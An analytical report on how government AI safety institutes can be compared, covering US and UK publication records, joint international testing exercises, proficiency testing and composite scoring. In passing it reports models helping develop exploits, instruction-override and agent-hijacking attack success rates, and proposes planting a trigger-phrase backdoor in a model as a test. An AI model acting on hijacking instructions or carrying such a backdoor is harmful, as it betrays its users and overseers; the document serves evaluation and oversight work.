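At advertised prices, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. This difference also matters to defenders, because an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus, which might partly compensate for the DeepSeek model's lower ability.

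The 2025 estimate came from internal tests, and the July study was the institute's first public analysis of the subject. Anyone who judged the institute by its publications in 2025 would have concluded that it wasn't measuring the gap.

### The American record

In May 2026, NIST put the US center's total at more than 40 evaluations. At least five reports on particular models were public by then, or roughly one for every eight evaluations, though a report may cover more than one evaluation. Two of the five were published jointly with the UK institute in late 2024, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The others were about Chinese models.

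CAISI first evaluated Chinese models in September 2025, when it compared several DeepSeek models with American ones. NIST concluded that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. Cost and adoption have more to do with commercial competition than with safety. CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in cybersecurity, software engineering, science and mathematics, and rated it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. According to *CAISI*, a page on the news aggregator PulseAugur, the center found in spring 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

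CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report, found GLM-5.2 as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. The model seemed to resist jailbreaks and agent hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models, but this offers little reassurance because people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards.

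The center combines each model's results from many tasks into a single score. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead should solve it about 91% of the time. The score makes models easy to compare, but its precision depends on how many tasks it is based on. Kimi K3's cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the others.

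The American and British institutes each published an assessment of GLM-5.2 in July 2026, and both found its hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's, at least on the UK institute's short tasks. Agreement like this is better evidence of good testing than the number of reports either institute has published. This evidence would be stronger if the two didn't work so closely together, since they may share tests and make the same mistakes.

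#### DualChem

In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the center. They concern knowledge that people could use for good or harm, such as how to synthesize a substance. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 leading models on it. The models generally answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. The researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

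DualChem is better evidence about safeguards than about whether a beginner could make a chemical weapon with a model's help. It shows that models often fail to act on risks they have identified, but only a trial with people, such as the British experiment on virus protocols, could show whether a beginner would succeed.

It is also hard to say who should get credit for DualChem. The government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale had experience building tests and published the results. It seems fair to credit the center with a share of one new method, but not with testing 30 models. The work was also slow, as the benchmark came out 20 months after the partnership began in February 2025.

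### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the story, the pause would last while the administration implemented the 2 June executive order. Gizmodo also described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. The order had already let the NSA's director decide when to share results from its classified benchmark with developers and researchers.

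In his letter of 26 June, Senator Budd asked the White House to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the center's work on DeepSeek helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's involvement and wanted the agency and the center to work together.

As of early December, the administration does not appear to have announced an end to the pause. But besides the July assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the center's news page on the NIST website lists a later item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August, and two guidance documents from the autumn. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News was therefore too broad in saying that the center had stopped publishing its research.

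All three models are Chinese, so the pause most likely applies only to American models, though nobody has published its terms. Even if a pause on every model had taken a few weeks to come into force, the item on GLM-5.3 would probably not have appeared.

The table counts the center's public reports on particular models.

| Period | On American models | On Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| November and December 2024 | 2, both with the UK | 0 |
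| 2025 | 0 | 2 |
| January to 8 June 2026 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 June to early December 2026 | 0 | 3, if the GLM-5.3 item is a test report |

A count of reports would therefore not show the pause. The center published three reports in the 17 months before the pause and apparently three in the six months after it, so its annual rate roughly tripled. Counting reports on American and foreign models separately doesn't show the pause either, because the center seems to have published no report devoted to an American model since 2024. The pause may have stopped reports that were nearly ready, but outsiders can't know how many.

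A complete halt in publication would mislead in the opposite direction, because an active institute would look closed to anyone judging by its reports alone. Suppose Northland, the imaginary institute that completes ten evaluations a year, normally publishes half of them. If its government stopped all publication in July, Northland would publish nothing for the rest of the year while completing another five evaluations.

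There is some evidence that American testing continued. In August, Semafor reported that people expected the administration's new testing framework to mirror evaluations already under way. But the framework is still secret, even though the administration and a nonprofit reached an agreement in September after a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

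### Guidance from the other institutes

Many institutes publish guidance on how to test models or respond to incidents, which is different from publishing test results. For example, the US center's latest guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. Developers may find it very useful, but it contains no test results for any model.

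Japan's publications are almost entirely of this kind. Singapore's institute provides testing tools, and the EU AI Office's work includes codes of practice for developers, which are closer to regulation than research. It is unclear whether the institutes of Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada or Australia, or the EU AI Office, published any test of a named model in 2025 or 2026 other than joint tests.

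An institute's guidance is stronger evidence of expertise if it includes lessons from the institute's own failed or surprising tests. Practical advice on red teaming is hard to write without having done any, but a committee can also compile a guide from other people's work.

Shared guidance is also hard to count. In February 2026 the international network published a list of agreed practices, announced in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. A longer guidance document followed in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If each of the network's ten members listed both documents as its own, the two publications would be counted as 20, and a member that had contributed one comment would get the same credit as the main author.

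### Security and the cost of secrecy

Institutes have good reasons to keep some of their work secret. Describing a jailbreak that still works shows people how to use it. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and Scale has held back DualChem's data so that models can't learn the answers in training. Developers may also refuse to share an unreleased model with testers who might reveal how it works.

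These reasons apply much more to test questions, attack methods and trade secrets than to overall results. Publishing the 73% figure for Mythos Preview gave defenders a reason to hurry without revealing any technique that attackers could copy.

Results about weak safeguards are a harder case, because they can direct criminals to the most helpful model. With a closed model, an institute can tell the developer privately and publish once the fault is fixed. That doesn't work for open-weight models, since a fix can't reach the copies people have already downloaded. The US center still published its finding that GLM-5.2 helps develop exploits. Publishing was probably right, because an attacker could discover this in minutes by asking the model, while many businesses would never have checked.

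Other governments lose the most when test results go unpublished. In 2025, a government deciding how quickly its hospitals had to replace old software would have wanted to know that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind. The UK institute had measured this gap but not published it. Close allies may have learned the figure privately, but countries without such ties would have had to guess or repeat the tests. The US pause makes this problem worse for American models, because few other bodies test them before release.

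The UK government (2025) gave transparency and public understanding among its reasons for publishing the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A more practical reason to publish methods is that outsiders can then find mistakes. If a secret evaluation contained an error like the one in Zero Energy's router, nobody outside the institute would know to allow for it.

### What institutes could disclose

An institute could make its output much easier to compare without revealing any findings. Every six months it could publish:

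- the number of models it tested and evaluations it completed, by type of risk, and how many took place before release
- the share of evaluations it has published, and the median time from completion to publication
- the number of faults it reported to developers, and how many they confirmed fixing
- the number of evaluations whose results it gave to other governments

The delay between completing an assessment and publishing it would be especially informative. CAISI (2026) completed its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release and published it nine days later. If an institute's typical delay jumped from nine days to six months, outsiders would know something had changed even if they couldn't see the results.

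Institutes could also describe their usual methods, such as the number of attempts per task, the token limit and whether safeguards were on. Standards for this are still developing. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments on draft guidance meant to make evaluations more transparent and reproducible. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) describes the UK institute's work on reproducibility with the EvalEval Coalition, a group of outside researchers.

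When an institute must keep a report secret, it could publish a hash of the file on the day it finishes the report. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one word of the file changes. When the institute eventually released the report, anyone could check that it matched the hash. This would make it difficult for officials to tone down a finding after the testers had finished, but officials could still pressure the testers before then.

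## Joint testing exercises as a direct comparison

Published results are hard to compare because each institute picks its own models and tests. In a joint testing exercise, several institutes design and run a test together. If they all put the same questions to the same model, any large difference between their scores must come from how they tested it. The international network of institutes has published three exercises since 2024. These exercises are good evidence of why results differ, but weaker evidence of which institutes are most capable, because members mostly divided the work instead of all doing the same work.

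### The network and its guidance

The network began work in November 2024, six months after the statement of intent in Seoul. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the members met in San Diego around that time, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. The new name suits the joint exercises better than the old one did, because all three were mainly about testing methods and the members did not intend them to show whether a model was safe to release.

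*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that software can grade. It does not cover red teaming, trials with people or the interpretation of results, and it refers readers elsewhere for most of the problems of testing agents. Its advice on comparability is more widely useful. Evaluators should always grade answers in the same way, but they may have to prompt each model differently to find out the most it can do. The network had already run into this problem in its first exercise.

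### November 2024: one model, three sets of scores

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the text doesn't answer, to catch models that make things up. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* acknowledges that both were probably too easy to distinguish between good models. This hardly mattered, because the pilot was meant to compare the testers' methods.

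On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Singapore nevertheless scored 89.9%, against 96.4% for the US and 94.8% for the UK. The teams shared their code and logs and found two causes. They had set different limits on the length of the model's output, and their software had different ways of finding the final answer in it. If the model's answer is correct but the software can't find it, the software marks it wrong. After the teams aligned their methods, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

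For SQuAD2.0, the teams agreed to write their prompts differently and see how the results changed. The US asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two gave basic instructions. The model's F1 score, which measures how closely its answers match the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 100, was 82.7 in the US test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the UK's. The gap of more than nine points between the US and the UK is not evidence that the British testers were less skilled, though anyone who saw only the two scores could easily have thought so.

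The third benchmark, MMMLU, tests knowledge in 14 languages. Only the US ran it, so there were no other results to compare. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. However, the US gave the model examples of reasoning only in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. The members concluded that they needed native speakers to help with tests of this kind.

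### February 2025: ten languages

Singapore and Japan led the multilingual part of the second exercise. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had about 700 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override a model's instructions. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts in total, though some languages got only part of the set.

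Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on its own platform, Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and reviewers from the member institutes checked its judgments. On average, the reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 points.

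The AI judge disagreed with the reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, and Telugu, at 15.0%. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the reviewers found 81 unacceptable and the judge missed 40 of them, so an institute that relied on the judge alone would have reported only about half of the failures.

Japan and Australia also ran the tests themselves, in Japanese and Mandarin, with the same settings but slightly different computing setups. In Japan's run, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Reviewers of Singapore's run also found weak resistance to these attacks in Japanese, with only about half of the answers acceptable for at least one model. Both runs therefore suggest a weakness in Japanese, but the figures are too rough to show whether they agree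 on its size.

Human reviewers also introduced differences. An English and a French reviewer read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French one thought they contained enough detail to act on. Canada's reviewer judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired, so a prompt about copying his poetry no longer tested anything. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the models' answers. But most languages had few reviewers, and the main results came from a single run.

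The UK led a separate part on cybersecurity. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this part tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and on 13,000 prompts from an internal French benchmark. Testers ran each task and prompt ten times, producing 800 samples for Cybench across English and Korean, and 130,000 for the French benchmark. The summary gives no success rates.

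This time the members agreed on their prompts in advance and used the UK's Inspect software, which saved them much of the work of reconciling results afterwards. But because one institute ran nearly all the cyber tests, there was little to compare between institutes.

### July 2025: agents

The third exercise tested AI agents, which plan and use tools as well as answer questions. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe its two parts in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity.

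The first part had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some were requests to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others combined a harmless request with agent hijacking (a malicious instruction hidden in a file or website). All the tools were simulated. A large closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average, with rates from 33% to 57% depending on the language. A smaller open-weight model averaged 23%.

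These pass rates reflect more than safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in execution. In Farsi, the agents seemed better than in English at resisting hidden malicious instructions. Canada's team suspected that the agents were just worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

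Two AI judges did worse than the single judge had done on chatbot answers. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports average disagreement with human reviewers of about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other. In most risk categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Even the members' analyses of the English results differ slightly. In the same report, Canada's section gives the closed model a pass rate of 57.1% in English, and France's gives 60%. The most likely reason is that they handled unclassifiable answers differently.

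France and Korea also ran their own experiments. France rewrote the judge's instructions and tested them with a model it hosted itself. Korea ran the closed model at 11 settings of "temperature", which controls how random the output is, and repeated each setting five times. It found that temperature had no significant effect on safety. It also tested six open-weight models and found that larger ones were usually safer.

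In the cyber part, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models, called E and F, on Cybench and on 79 easier tasks from the InterCode benchmark. With the standard prompt, Model E solved 67.5% of the InterCode tasks and 10.5% of Cybench, and Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference.

The three institutes first checked that their setups were consistent. Each then varied different settings, and a statistical model combined all the runs, so the exercise compared settings more than it compared institutes.

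Its results still give reason for caution when comparing institutes. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files, in 40% of Model F's failed InterCode attempts and 13% of Model E's. An institute with a better-maintained environment might have reported higher scores for both models.

The report also contradicts itself. Its results section shows that higher temperatures hurt Model E and not Model F, but its key findings and UK AISI's summary state the reverse. The report was published with this mistake even though teams from nine members worked on it, so joint authorship does not prove that several institutes checked a document.

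### Who designed the tests and who ran them

In November 2026, Adan and colleagues analyzed the three exercises to find out who controlled them. Their framework has four dimensions:

- Power is control over the evaluation. It consists of design authority, which is control over what the evaluation tests and how, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access it needs.
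- Access covers the terms on which an evaluator can use those resources, including for how long, and whether it runs models itself or works on someone else's results.
- Adequacy is whether the evaluation is rigorous enough for its purpose and fits the places it is supposed to inform.
- Independence is whether the evaluator can choose what to test, publish the results and continue the work without anyone else's approval.

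The paper also distinguishes two levels of design authority. A member with "framework authority" sets the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it. A member with "content authority" supplies tasks, data or languages within rules that others set.

The researchers made one record for each member in each exercise, for a total of 29 rather than 30 because the US did not take part in the third exercise. For design, they noted whether the member led the exercise or part of it, created something new, such as tasks or measures, or only translated, reviewed and analyzed. For infrastructure, they noted whether it ran the main tests, ran tests of its own, or had no recorded runs. Three researchers coded the cases independently and settled their disagreements by discussion.

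In the table, "reviewed" means that native speakers checked the models' answers. Seven entries are "not documented" because the pilot's report names only its three leaders.

| Member | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led; ran main tests | Led; ran main tests | Led; ran main tests | 3 |
| UK | Led; ran main tests | Led cyber part; ran main tests | Led cyber part; ran main tests | 3 |
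| Australia | Not documented | Ran own tests in Mandarin | Ran cyber tests; added measures | 2 |
| US | Led; ran main tests | Advised on cyber analysis | Did not take part | 1 |
| Japan | Not documented | Co-led; translated; ran own tests | Translated and reviewed | 1 |
| France | Not documented | Supplied cyber benchmark; reviewed | Supplied tasks; ran own variations | 1 |
| South Korea | Not documented | Translated and reviewed | Translated and reviewed; ran own variations | 1 |
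| EU AI Office | Not documented | Advised on cyber analysis | Ran cyber tests | 1 |
| Canada | Not documented | Translated and reviewed | Translated and reviewed; analyzed cyber runs | 0 |
| Kenya | Not documented | Reviewed Kiswahili answers | Wrote ten tasks; translated and reviewed; analyzed cyber runs | 0 |

The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analyzing the results. Kenya's role grew only from reviewing and analyzing answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise to writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, with the tools for them, in the third. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules, and there is no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise. Like Kenya, France, Korea and Australia contributed substantially to the design of the third exercise without leading it, but all three ran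 models.

National income doesn't fully explain the pattern, because Canada had no recorded runs either. The EU AI Office was in the opposite position to Kenya, since it ran cyber tests that others had designed.

Adan and colleagues conclude that access without control can keep participants dependent on the leaders. They recommend that every participant lead part of an exercise, get direct access to the models, and be free to reuse the data and tools afterwards.

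The case for the present arrangement is efficiency. The three institutes in the pilot met every week and had to debug one another's code, while the second exercise saved time by using a common setup. It makes sense for one institute to run the tests if the members want a single clean set of results, but more of them have to run tests if the aim is to build capacity or find out who has it, even if this is slower.

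The finding also rests on few cases. Only eight of the 29 records show a member leading, and six of those belong to Singapore and the UK. Sources disagree about a possible ninth. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan as a leader of the third exercise, but Seah and colleagues name only Singapore and the UK. If Japan did lead, it would be an exception to the pattern, because it has no recorded model runs in that exercise.

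Records of participation can miss contributions too. The US center built the version of Cybench used in the third exercise, but it has no record for that exercise because it wasn't a participant. The paper credits Canada with Cantonese and Farsi in the second exercise but leaves out Telugu, which Vij and colleagues also credit to Canada.

### What a role shows about capacity

A recorded run is good evidence that a member could do a job of that size at that time, but it may not be evidence of much more. Japan's institute, for example, co-led the second exercise and ran its own tests in February 2025, but 14 months later the Japanese government concluded that it couldn't yet evaluate models itself. These could both be true, because putting several hundred ready-made prompts to an open-weight model is much easier than building a test for the most advanced models, and Japan's partner organizations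 may have done some of the work.

Australia ran models in two exercises before it had an institute. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) says the department drew on experts from five other organizations, including the Gradient Institute and Data61, which is part of the national science agency, CSIRO. This is evidence that Australia could assemble a capable team, but not that the institute that opened in 2026 employs one.

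The lack of a recorded run is even weaker evidence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the division of work doesn't establish whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone. "None recorded" means only that a report doesn't mention a run, and reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than the other members'.

A member's role can also be a poor guide to what it could do alone, because a sensible division of labor gives each member the work where it is most useful to the group. Even if Kenya and Singapore were equally good at running models, it would make sense for Kenya to check answers in Kiswahili and for Singapore, which already had a suitable platform, to run the tests.

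A follow-up test would need few resources, because the data from the second exercise are public and Gemma 2 is small enough to run on a single data-center chip. Kenya and Canada could each rerun the tests in their own languages and compare their results with Singapore's. This would show whether each country can run such a test and, if not, whether it lacks chips, engineers or something else.

### How laboratories check one another

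Physical laboratories have a stronger method of comparison, called proficiency testing. An organizer might send every laboratory a sample of the same water, containing a known amount of lead. Each laboratory measures the lead in its usual way, without knowing the right answer, and the organizer scores the result:

z = (x − X)/s

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value, and s is the spread in results that the organizer considers normal for competent laboratories. A score between −2 and 2 is usually satisfactory. A score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and a score beyond 3 in either direction means that something has gone wrong.

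Suppose the imaginary institutes Northland, Southland and Eastland take part in such a test with a fourth, Westland. They all download the same open-weight model, so Southland's lack of agreements with developers doesn't matter. Each gives the model ten attempts at each of 200 hacking tasks and reports the success rate. The organizer has set the accepted spread at 4 percentage points. The table gives each institute's z-score for two possible reference values.

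| Institute | Success rate | z if X is 40% | z if X is 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | 42% | +0.5 | −1.75 |
| Southland | 37% | −0.75 | −3.0 |
| Eastland | 26% | −3.5 | −5.75 |
| Westland | 49% | +2.25 | 0 |

With a reference value of 40%, Northland and Southland do well. Eastland fails because its software stopped many attempts too early. Westland gets a warning, but it made no mistake. Its testers wrote better prompts and gave the model better tools, so the model solved more tasks.

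When the ability being tested is dangerous, Westland's result is arguably the most accurate of the four, because a determined attacker would also try to get the most out of the model. If the organizer makes 49% the reference value for this reason, Westland gets a perfect score and Southland comes close to failing, although no institute has changed its result.

A reference value is hard to fix for AI mainly because a model's success rate depends on its prompts, tools and limits, whereas the amount of lead in a water sample is the same whoever measures it. The accepted spread is just as hard to choose. If Singapore's 77.5 on SQuAD2.0 is the reference value and the accepted spread is 2 points, the American result has a z-score of +2.6 and the British result has one of −2.1, so both get a warning. With a spread of 3 points, both are satisfactory.

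Chance limits how small the spread can be. With 2,000 attempts and a true success rate of 40%, the standard error is about 1 point. With 200 attempts, it would be about 3.5 points, nearly as large as the accepted spread of 4 points. About one competent institute in 50 would then get a warning by chance alone.

#### Where a reference value could come from

Organizers of physical tests often use the participants' average or median as the reference value. The AI network is too small for this to work well. Only eight members have ever run models in a joint exercise, and several of them share software, so a single software fault could skew the reference value.

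An expert institute could also set the value. The UK's would be the obvious choice, but the test would then partly measure how closely the other institutes follow its methods.

A third option is to plant a known fault in a model, as a chemist adds a known amount of lead to water. The organizer could train an open-weight model to misbehave whenever its input contains a certain phrase, then ask each institute to find the phrase. The organizer would know the right answer for certain. But the exercise would test only one skill, and a planted fault may be much easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident.

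Splitting the test along the lines of the network's guidance would also help. In one round, every institute would use the same model files, prompts, limits and grading software. A reference value would then be meaningful, and the z-score would show whether an institute can run a test correctly. Such a round would have caught the problem in the pilot. With a reference value of 96% on GSM8K and an accepted spread of 1 point, Singapore's first score has a z-score of about −6.

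In another round, the institutes could choose their own prompts and tools, and the organizer would rank them by the highest success rate that others could reproduce. This would reward Westland's skill instead of treating it as an error.

A round on grading would need no computing power. A panel of experts would first agree on reference grades for a few hundred answers. Every institute would then get the same answers and decide which were unacceptable. Members with no recorded model runs could take part on equal terms, at least if the answers were in a language that all the reviewers read well.

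Closed models are less suitable for any of these rounds. A developer can change a model between two institutes' tests, so that they test different versions, and some institutes wouldn't get access at all.

Physical testing schemes usually keep each laboratory's score confidential. The AI network might have to do the same, since few institutes would take part if their poor scores were made public. A government that wanted to rely on another country's institute could still ask the institute for its scores.

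## Combining the measures

An institute could get a perfect score on a proficiency test and still have too few staff to test more than one model a year. A government that wants to compare whole institutes therefore has to consider several measures together. It can add them into a single score, list them side by side as a profile, or use them to judge whether an institute can do a particular task.

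### A single score

Statisticians call a single score made from several measures a composite indicator, and the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) explains how to build one. The measures come in different units, such as dollars and people, so the analyst first has to convert them to a common scale. A popular method, min-max scaling, gives the lowest institute on each measure a 0 and the highest a 1, and places the others in between:

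scaled value = (institute's figure − lowest figure) / (highest figure − lowest figure)

Take three of the imaginary institutes, Northland, Southland and Westland. Suppose Southland's government has made it the largest of the three, though developers still don't give it early access to their models. Westland is small, but its testers are very good. The table gives invented figures for each, with the scaled values in brackets.

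| Measure | Northland | Southland | Westland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $30m (0.5) | $50m (1) | $10m (0) |
| Technical staff | 50 (0.5) | 80 (1) | 20 (0) |
| Developers that give early access | 4 (1) | 0 (0) | 3 (0.75) |
| Cyber ranges that no model has solved | 0 (0) | 1 (0.5) | 2 (1) |

Northland's budget, for example, becomes (30 − 10)/(50 − 10), or 0.5. The analyst then multiplies each scaled value by a weight and adds up the results. The simplest choice is to give all four measures the same weight, 25%. But most of an institute's budget pays for its staff, so equal weights arguably count size twice, and the OECD warns about this kind of double counting. Another analyst might give budget and staff 15% each, early access 40% and cyber ranges 30%, reasoning that an institute without early access can't test an unreleased model at all.

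| Weights | Northland | Southland | Westland | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 50 | 62.5 | 43.8 | Southland, Northland, Westland |
| 15%, 15%, 40%, 30% | 55 | 45 | 60 | Westland, Northland, Southland |

The ranking reverses completely, although only the weights have changed. Both sets of weights are reasonable, and the OECD calls all weights "essentially value judgements". A government that could set the weights after seeing the figures could often decide which institute ranks first.

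The scaling step can also change the ranking. Suppose a fourth institute joins the comparison. It has a budget of $210 million, most of which it passes on as grants, and mid-range figures on every other measure. Southland's scaled budget falls from 1 to 0.2, and Northland's from 0.5 to 0.1. With equal weights, Westland now scores 43.8, Southland 42.5 and Northland 40, so Westland has moved from last of the three to first because of another institute's grants. Subtracting pass-through spending beforehand would prevent this distortion, but any extreme figure can have the same effect.

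A more basic problem is that adding up scores lets strengths offset weaknesses. Southland comes first under equal weights even though it has never seen an unreleased model. The OECD's alternative is to multiply the scaled values, which penalizes a very low figure more heavily. That doesn't work here because each institute has at least one zero, so all three would score zero. Westland's zeros mean only that it is the smallest of the three, not that it has no money or staff.

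Most people find a single composite indicator easier to understand than a dozen separate measures, and a ranking attracts journalists and politicians who are unlikely to read a table of GPU hours. That attention could help a campaign for more funding, but a composite is much less helpful to a government deciding whether to act on another institute's test results.

### A profile

The table of raw figures is already a profile, showing that Southland has the most money, Northland the best access and Westland the hardest tests. Readers can weigh these strengths by their own priorities. The earlier scores for access to models were kept separate for the same reason.

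Comparing profiles sometimes produces a ranking without any weights. Suppose Eastland has a budget of $5 million, 15 technical staff, no early access and no unsolved ranges. Northland, Southland and Westland each match or beat it on every measure, so no choice of weights could put Eastland ahead of any of them. But each of those three beats the other two on at least one measure, so their order depends on the weights.

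The ranking of the UK and US institutes may also depend on how the measures are weighted. The UK institute has more money, staff and published tests, but the US center may have agreements with more developers. An analyst who counted only agreements could therefore rank the US first, though few people would choose that weighting.

The main drawback of a profile is that it leaves the hardest part, weighing the measures against each other, to the reader. A minister with little time may look at the longest row of figures and ask which institute is better. Each government can also quote the row that makes its own institute look best.

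### A threshold test

A threshold test checks whether an institute can do a specific task by a deadline. For example, to test an unreleased model for hacking ability within 30 days, an institute needs early access from at least one developer, a cyber range that the best current models can't solve, and perhaps five people to run the test and check the results.

| Requirement | Northland | Southland | Westland |
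|---|---|---|---|
| Early access from a developer | Yes | No | Yes |
| A range that no model has solved | No | Yes | Yes |
| Five available technical staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can do the task | No | No | Yes |

Only Westland passes, although it came last under equal weights. Southland's extra money and staff don't help, because it can't get the model. Northland could pass without spending much if it borrowed a range from Westland, as the US center did when it used the UK's range to test Kimi K3. Southland would pass as it is if the task were to test an open-weight model instead.

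Threshold tests have their own weaknesses. An institute that needs 31 days gets the same failing result as one that needs 300. A government can set an easy task and announce that its institute has passed. A pass can also expire quickly because models keep improving. Now that models have solved the Zero Energy range, the UK institute might fail this test on a strict reading until it finishes a harder one.

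The best evidence for a pass is a dated example. The Kimi K3 assessment, for instance, shows that the UK and US institutes together could assess that kind of model in well under 30 days. A statement that an institute has "the capability" to do this, without an example, is much weaker evidence.

A threshold test is the most useful of the three methods for a government deciding whether to rely on another institute, because its pass-or-fail result most closely matches that decision. A profile should accompany it to show how narrowly the institute passed or why it failed. A single score adds little to these two and can hide a decisive weakness.

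### The World Internet Conference's indicators

The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organization, combines a profile with threshold rules in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026). The report assesses how prepared 24 countries are to govern advanced AI, using 22 indicators built from 130 yes-or-no items. Each country gets one of five tiers on each indicator, from S at the top to D at the bottom. The researchers check the conditions for each tier from the top down and assign the first one the country meets. They use no weights and don't count the items a country passes.

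The rules for the indicator on safety research are as follows.

| Tier | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | A national safety research body or program, dedicated government funding, an official method or framework for assessing AI risk, and an official research report since 2024 |
| A | The body or program, the report, and at least one of the funding and the framework |
| B | Any one of the body or program, the framework and the report |
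| C | Safety research by domestic institutions since 2024, or participation in international safety research or joint evaluations |
| D | None of the above conditions met |

Dedicated funding alone doesn't earn a country even a C, and the amount doesn't affect the grade at any level. Australia's A$29.9 million for its institute and the UK's £240 million would both count as a "yes".

A separate indicator, on coordination and regulators, includes an item for having a national AI safety institute or an equivalent body. A country with an institute and nothing else on the list earns a C. A country without an institute can get an A if it has a coordinating body, a regulator with legal powers over AI, and a record of recent work from either. Only the S tier requires an institute, and it also requires all six other items. Japan's institute, which could not evaluate models itself in April 2026, meets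 this item just as the UK institute does.

Companies' work can also count toward a country's tier. One item on red teaming covers whether domestic institutions have published results for particular models, and its sources include developers' own system cards. The US could therefore pass this item because of OpenAI's publications, even if US government testers published nothing.

The indicators can still show which basic arrangements many countries lack. Nearly half of the 24 countries reached S or A on safety research, fewer than 40% on red teaming and auditing, and about a quarter on reporting incidents. But the indicators are a poor way to distinguish between countries that already have institutes.

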